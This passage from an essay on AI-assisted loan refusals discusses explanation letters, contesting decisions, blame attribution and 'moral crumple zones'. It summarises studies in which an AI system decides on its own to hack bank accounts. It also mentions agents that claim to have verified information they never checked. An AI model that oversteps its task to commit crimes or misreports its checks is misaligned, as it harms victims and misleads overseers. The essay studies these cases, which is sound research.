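At work, people often don't read the whole record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise interviews in which 17 software developers described making spot checks and relying on rules of thumb. They also cite a study in which four engineers paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of their assistant's output. A loan officer with dozens of files to review would probably do the same.

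A bank could therefore test its letters by giving volunteers practice letters, some containing a planted error, and counting how many errors they find. It shouldn't judge the letters by asking applicants whether they were clear. Real applicants have an advantage over the people in these experiments because they know their own finances. If an AI agent misread savings of 40 as 4, an applicant would probably spot the mistake at once if the letter gave the reason as "savings of 4, from your March statement", but not if it gave only "insufficient savings".

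Showing that evidence is missing can also be useful. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to find a wheelchair-accessible bar near a museum and answered from "domain knowledge" without getting the information from any page. A display of its evidence would be empty. If the bank's agent reports that it verified someone's savings but the display contains no savings statement, an officer could see that the agent may not have checked.

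### What people need in order to contest a refusal

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) take the view that an explanation should help someone use their legal rights. They contacted about 30 experts on AI and data protection law, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews. In the questionnaire, the experts played a bank's internal legal adviser and judged explanations of loan refusals by a model that was right about 82% of the time on test data.

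The explanations came in four forms: average SHAP values for the whole model, SHAP values for one customer, a table of counterfactuals, and a pair of if-then rules. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information. They didn't agree that any form complied with the GDPR, and their view of compliance depended closely on whether the explanation would let customers exercise their rights. This fits the European Court's reasoning in CK's case.

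Each expert judged the same forms of explanation for a customer the model had correctly rated as high-risk and for one it had wrongly rated as high-risk. Their answers differed little between the two cases. A sample of nine is too small to rule out a difference, but the result isn't surprising, because a SHAP value or a counterfactual describes how the model got from the data to the score, and that description looks much the same whether or not the customer would have repaid.

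So an applicant can rarely use such an explanation to show that the prediction was wrong. To dispute the data or the lending rules, they need to know where the data came from and why each item was relevant. State and colleagues similarly assume that the person needs the reasons for the decision, the rules it was based on and its logic.

Lawyers' opinions can't establish what applicants would do, though, and none of these experiments followed anyone through an appeal. A bank could run that test itself by choosing at random which version of a letter people receive. It would have to look at who appeals as well as how many. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 refusals rest on a data error:

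| Letter | Appeals against the 100 mistaken refusals | Appeals against the other 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Current letter | 10 | 90 |
| More encouraging letter | 20 | 180 |
| Letter that lists the data used | 30 | 72 |

These figures are invented. The second letter doubles the appeals without helping people judge whether they have a good case. The third produces about as many appeals as the current letter, but three times as many of them concern real mistakes. To run the comparison, the bank would have to recheck the data for a sample of people who didn't appeal, because otherwise it wouldn't know how many mistakes went unchallenged.

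### Who seems to have caused the harm?

The letter also affects how readers see the people and systems it mentions. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants short stories about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts. In the first story, a user asks the system to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to hack a bank.

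Fifty people rated how much the AI and the user had each caused the losses, and how much each was to blame, on scales from 0 to 100. The AI scored 80.4 for causing the losses and the user 42.2. For blame, the AI scored 78.4 and the user 45. People rated the AI and the user separately, so the two scores needn't add up to 100.

A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. When the user explicitly ordered the hacking, the result reversed, and participants gave the user 82 for causing the losses and the AI 62. The gap in blame was even wider, with 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. But when the AI chose the goal as well as the method, the ratings were about the same as when it chose only the method, so they seem to have depended on who decided on the hacking.

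These judgements don't follow the but-for test. When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, yet they rated the user as much more of a cause. Someone who reads that a refusal required both the officer and the model may therefore still decide that one of them caused it.

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. The table compares how strongly participants rated a human and an AI as causes when each played the same role.

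| Part in the story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 82 | 56 |
| Carried out the order to hack | 84 | 62 |
| Asked only for money | 51 | 27 |
| Chose to hack and did it | 93 | 80 |

The human gets the higher rating in every row, though different groups read the two versions. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse an instruction. That would explain why the gap is smallest in the last row, where the AI made the choice itself.

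Another version added the company that developed the AI. In the first story, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had learned in testing that the system could attack banks but released it anyway. In the second, the user asked only for money, the AI chose to hack, and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both, about level with the user in the first and the AI in the second. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings, especially in the second story, but barely changed the AI's. Both stories described a developer who had behaved badly, so they don't show what happens when a letter merely mentions who built the model.

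Splitting the AI into parts had a similar effect. When the story described a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out, the rating of the user who had asked only for money fell from 51 to 25, even though the user had done the same thing in both versions. Carro and Lagnado also report that the AI's rating fell from 80 to 69, but the lower figure is for the language model alone. The tool that did the hacking was rated 78, almost as high as the undivided AI.

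### From hacking to a loan refusal

A loan refusal differs from these stories in ways that could change the ratings. Nobody in the bank is obviously committing a crime, and, unlike in the first story, the model acts first and a person makes the final decision. The closest match is the version in which an AI tells a person what to do and the person does it. Participants gave that person 84 and the AI 56, which suggests that readers might see the officer as the main cause. But people could expect the person in the story to refuse to hack a bank, while accepting a model's advice is a normal part of the officer's job.

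Earlier research doesn't settle the question either. According to Carro and Lagnado's review, people blamed automated vehicles more than the humans involved, judged humans and AI similarly in healthcare, and blamed a robot less than a person for the same decision in farming. A bank would have to test the sentence "an officer confirmed the refusal" on readers to know how they will interpret it.

### Does explaining a decision move the blame?

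Explanations might help powerful organisations avoid blame. In a 2022 paper, Lima and others argued that people may blame a system because it appears to explain its own decisions, or blame the people it affects because the explanation seems to give them control. A sentence such as "With savings of 16, the model would have recommended approval" is useful to the applicant, but others could take it to mean that the refusal was the applicant's fault. Similarly, showing an officer an explanation of the score could make any mistake look like the officer's, because the officer "had all the information".

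In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) tested how explanations affect blame in three studies with 1,153 people. In the first, a company's AI system rejects a job applicant called Taylor. Participants saw either no explanation from the system, or one attributing the rejection to her lack of experience or to her being a woman. They then rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the company deserved. In the other two studies, a hospital system wrongly gives Taylor low priority, and she then either gets medication or dies.

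Across the three studies, an ordinary explanation did not change how much people blamed the developer, the organisation using the system or the AI. A discriminatory explanation increased blame for the developer and, to a lesser extent, the organisation, but not for the AI. Taylor's death increased blame mainly for the organisation. People who thought a machine could deserve blame did blame the AI, but they didn't blame the developer any less.

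This is evidence against the idea that any explanation will shift blame. It is much weaker evidence about blame for an overseer or an applicant, because the stories had no individual overseer and nobody rated how much blame Taylor deserved. The explanations were also single sentences that didn't tell her what to change. Lima and colleagues mention an older study in which a machine's explanation of its own mistake made people blame its users less, so the effect may depend on the setting.

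The results do show that the bank whose model takes points off people from a certain district would clearly benefit from lying about it. Admitting it would probably make people blame the bank and the developer more, while citing "insufficient savings" probably wouldn't. Lima and colleagues warn that people in power could use explanations to shift perceived responsibility away from themselves. The bank could do this just by giving a respectable but false reason, without blaming anyone else.

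### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), this person tends to be the nearest operator, because their failure to step in is usually what observers can see most easily and they are often the easiest person to sue.

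*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of the Uber test car in Tempe, whose safety driver was charged with negligent homicide although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim. But she had been looking at her phone, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) allows that an operator in a moral crumple zone may deserve some blame, though they could not have caused the harm without the technology around them. The operator may also have had too little time or wrong information, or may have stopped expecting trouble because the system had worked well for so long.

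An overseer is in a moral crumple zone when people blame them more than their control justifies. Neither Carro and Lagnado nor Lima and colleagues tested this. Carro and Lagnado's first result counts against a simple version of the idea, because participants didn't automatically blame the human. The role swap gives the idea some support, since participants rated a human as more of a cause than an AI in the same role. So does the user's lower rating when the story included a careless developer. If mentioning a developer's carelessness also lowers ratings of overseers, a letter that leaves out a developer's known mistake will make the officer look worse.

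### How responsible do overseers feel?

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied the overseer's side of the problem. In their experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, and people had seven seconds to choose one. Software greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, which left six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. The right action was available in every emergency except the last, when every action led to a crash.

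People with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else. They also felt that they had contributed less to it and had known less. People with two, four and six actions did not differ in these ways, so one real alternative seems to have been enough to make people feel responsible.

Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues think this option was probably a "pseudo-choice", because doing nothing could not resolve the emergency. A loan officer is in a similar position if the only alternative to "confirm" is to send the file back to a queue where nobody can approve it.

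The people with one option also made the best decisions, because the software had already chosen for them. Restricting overseers can therefore improve results while removing much of the reason to call them responsible. It is unclear whether people shift that responsibility to the AI. The paper's abstract says their ratings of the AI did not change, but its results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six options. The drone was simulated and the participants weren't trained operators, so professionals may feel differently.

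Nobody asked outsiders to judge these overseers. Someone who learned only that the overseer chose the action before the crash could easily blame them as much as they would blame a person who had six options. A moral crumple zone seems most likely to arise when the reader doesn't know what the overseer could have done.

### Naming the officer, the model and the developer

The bank can reduce that mismatch by describing what the officer was able to do. Readers told only that "an officer confirmed the refusal" may assume the officer was free to approve the loan. If approval would have needed a manager's signature, the letter should include that.

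"Our model recommended refusal" is also incomplete, because it leaves out the people who set the threshold at 0.60. Carro and Lagnado's participants readily treated an AI as the main cause when they were told it had acted on its own initiative. Writing "the AI decided" in a letter could have the same effect even when the model only applied the bank's rule.

The letter should list the developer among the causes only if there is evidence that something it did affected the result, such as releasing the model with a known fault in how it reads savings. Without such evidence, the bank can identify the developer as the supplier but shouldn't hint that it was at fault. The same applies to software components. A letter that lists a scoring model, a document reader and a data service, but describes the staff only as "our team", could make the staff seem less important than they were. If the bank describes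 each part of the software, it should also say who chose the threshold, designed the officer's screen and decided how many files an officer handles in a day.
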